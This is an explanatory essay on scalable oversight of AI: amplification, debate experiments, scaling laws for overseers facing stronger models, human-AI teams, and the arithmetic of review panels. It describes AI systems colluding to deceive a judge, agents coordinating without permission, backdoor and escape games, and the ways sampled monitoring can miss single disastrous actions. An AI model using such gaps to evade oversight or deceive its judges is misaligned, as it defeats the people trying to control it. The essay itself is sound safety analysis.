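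The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. It can work for every hard question only if each one can be split, perhaps over many levels, into pieces that limited people can answer and recombine. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that the research organisation Ought called this way of dividing tasks among people "factored cognition".

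Christiano and colleagues point out that coordinating copies of an AI should be easier than running a firm. The copies can work one after another, they have no office politics, and ten of them need only do slightly better than one for training to make progress. They also cite the success of human organisations, which shows that many hard tasks can be divided, but not that all of them can.

Some flaws lie only in how the pieces fit together. Suppose A is cheap to build because the builders would close a bridge that its buses need. One helper could estimate the cost correctly and another the journey times, and the person at the top would still discover the conflict only if she thought to ask about it. Mistakes can also accumulate, as in Juliano's trusted sequence. Three questions that each split into three more give 13 steps, counting the final decision. If each step is right 95 per cent of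 the time, all 13 are right only 51 per cent of the time.

The 2018 experiments tested a much narrower point. A model learned to solve five kinds of artificial problem, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It learned almost as quickly from amplification as from the right answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to a procedure for splitting the problems, whereas learning from the right answers took tens of millions of examples. But a fixed program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions. The trained model may also reason differently from the way its teachers split the problem, so even successful amplification lets people control what a model learns from but not how it reaches its answers.

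### Letting two machines argue

People could also use one machine to find another's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two equally capable systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that system. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

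Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. One system, Alice, says 173, but the right answer is 172. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Another system, Bob, points out a half she has counted wrongly. Alice divides that half in the same way, and after ten divisions in all, they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. Because Bob has shown where to look, the judge never has to count the primes.

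Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Computer scientists call an algorithm polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve a class of problems called P. If a machine proposes solutions for the judge to check, they can solve the class NP. With debate, they can solve PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the first debater should win if

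∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

This means the first debater can make a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies in *x*₁, the first debater has an answer *x*₂, and so on until the judge *H* accepts the first debater's side of question *q*.

The theorem makes several idealising assumptions:

- The debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes or prejudices.
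- The number of rounds can grow with the problem, and the judge follows all of them.
- The debaters really compete. Two systems could instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that AI systems can coordinate without permission.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for this reason. Later proofs relax some of the assumptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2023 version in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. A 2025 version aims to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

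### Whether debate helps real judges

The 2018 experiment used a small neural network as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In a debate, two programs that could see the whole digit, one honest and one dishonest, claimed different answers and took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose the honest program's answer 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The dishonest program could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. When it did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel debates. The honest program also chose informative pixels, so some of the gain may have come from that help rather than from the argument between the programs.

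Later researchers therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which one machine argues for a single answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, however, when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently produce better answers than the judges gave on their own. So some of debate's earlier success may have come from giving judges evidence they could not see for themselves.

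Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judges, none of them experts in the topics. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. The researchers also tested panels and AI judges.

| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
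|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but single judges still chose the false statement in 42 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The panels did better, by about as much as we should expect from voting. By Condorcet's formula, if independent judges are each right 57.6 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 61 per cent of the time and a majority vote of seven 66 per cent. None of the methods for combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority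 switched to the right one. In diverse panels, it was the judges in a mistaken minority who switched more often.

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps, using a version in which one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic of equal ability agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate improved judgements over consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges gained 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single good critique. Five pairings are too few to establish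 a rule, but the result fits the earlier point that a group benefits from a right answer only if its members can recognise it.

### As the gap in ability widens

Overseers who can manage a slightly stronger machine may fail against a much stronger one. To study this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured ability with Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often overseers would succeed against a machine with 400 points more general ability.

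| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate is hardly better than a coin toss. The other games are harder to compare with it, because an overseer acting at random would almost never win them. In Mafia, the villagers' five-to-one majority did not make up for the gap in ability, though Engels and colleagues did not test whether more villagers would have done better. All four figures are projections from trends, and the models played a deceptive AI only because researchers told them to.

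The estimates already allow overseers to cross the gap in stages, through a trusted sequence of models. Stages help only when the overseer starts with an advantage. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, a 400-point advantage. Against a machine 400 points stronger, it wins half the time. With two stages of 200 points, it wins each 76 per cent of the time and both 58 per cent of the time. With four stages of 100 points, it wins all four only 52 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. An overseer with no initial advantage does best with a single stage, and wins only 9 per cent of the time.

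The group also has to keep succeeding. If each round of oversight has an independent 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without one is just under half.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

A simpler arrangement is to let an AI advise a person who makes the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the pair's best member, meaning whichever of them did better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the shortfall as 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a typical result from the 50th to about the 41st percentile.

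Combinations of people and AI tended to do well when the people were better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. MIT Sloan (2024) adds that they often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, and giving people the final decision made the results worse. People who are worse at a task may also be worse at knowing when to overrule a machine.

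This is discouraging for oversight of a more capable machine, but an overseer can provide useful control even if she makes decisions less accurate on average. Suppose she wrongly overrules 400 of a machine's 10,000 decisions, at a cost of $1,000 each, and prevents one disaster that would have cost $1 million. She still saves $600,000. The AI systems in these experiments are also several years old. Newer ones may give better explanations, but they outperform people on more tasks, and combinations did worst when the AI outperformed people.

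### When more overseers help

How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a machine's plan is dangerous. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice 97 per cent of the time. But if a fifth of dangerous plans would fool every human reviewer, no number of reviewers will catch more than 80 per cent. Giving some of them different tools or information would then help more than hiring more people like them.

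The reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. If any one of them can stop a plan, the ten independent reviewers will stop 97 per cent of the dangerous ones. If six have to agree, they will stop only about 5 per cent, because most of them will usually notice nothing. But giving everyone a veto also blocks more safe plans. If each reviewer raises a false alarm about 2 per cent of safe plans, the group will block 18 per cent of them.

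A group can more easily catch dangers without blocking useful work when its members can check the machine's work. A reviewer who finds a danger can demonstrate it to colleagues who missed it, and colleagues can investigate a false alarm and dismiss it. The group can then let any member pause a plan and require wider agreement to cancel it. If nobody can demonstrate who is right, the group has to choose between missing dangers and blocking a great deal of useful work.

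If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and each needs five minutes of review, about 104 people working eight hours a day can keep up. A thousand copies of the system would need about 104,000 people. Reviewers could instead check a random 1 per cent of actions. This would soon reveal a common fault, but it would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single disastrous action. Adding reviewers also can't help when an action does its damage in a minute and takes an hour to understand, unless the machine has to wait for approval.

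*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production to supervise systems that may outperform their overseers. It also reports no known research on how people could keep up with all the programs and experiments AI systems would produce if they took over AI research.

People's power to stop a machine can also weaken as they come to rely on the machine. A hospital that could no longer treat its patients without an AI system would hesitate to switch it off, however many of its staff had the authority to do so.
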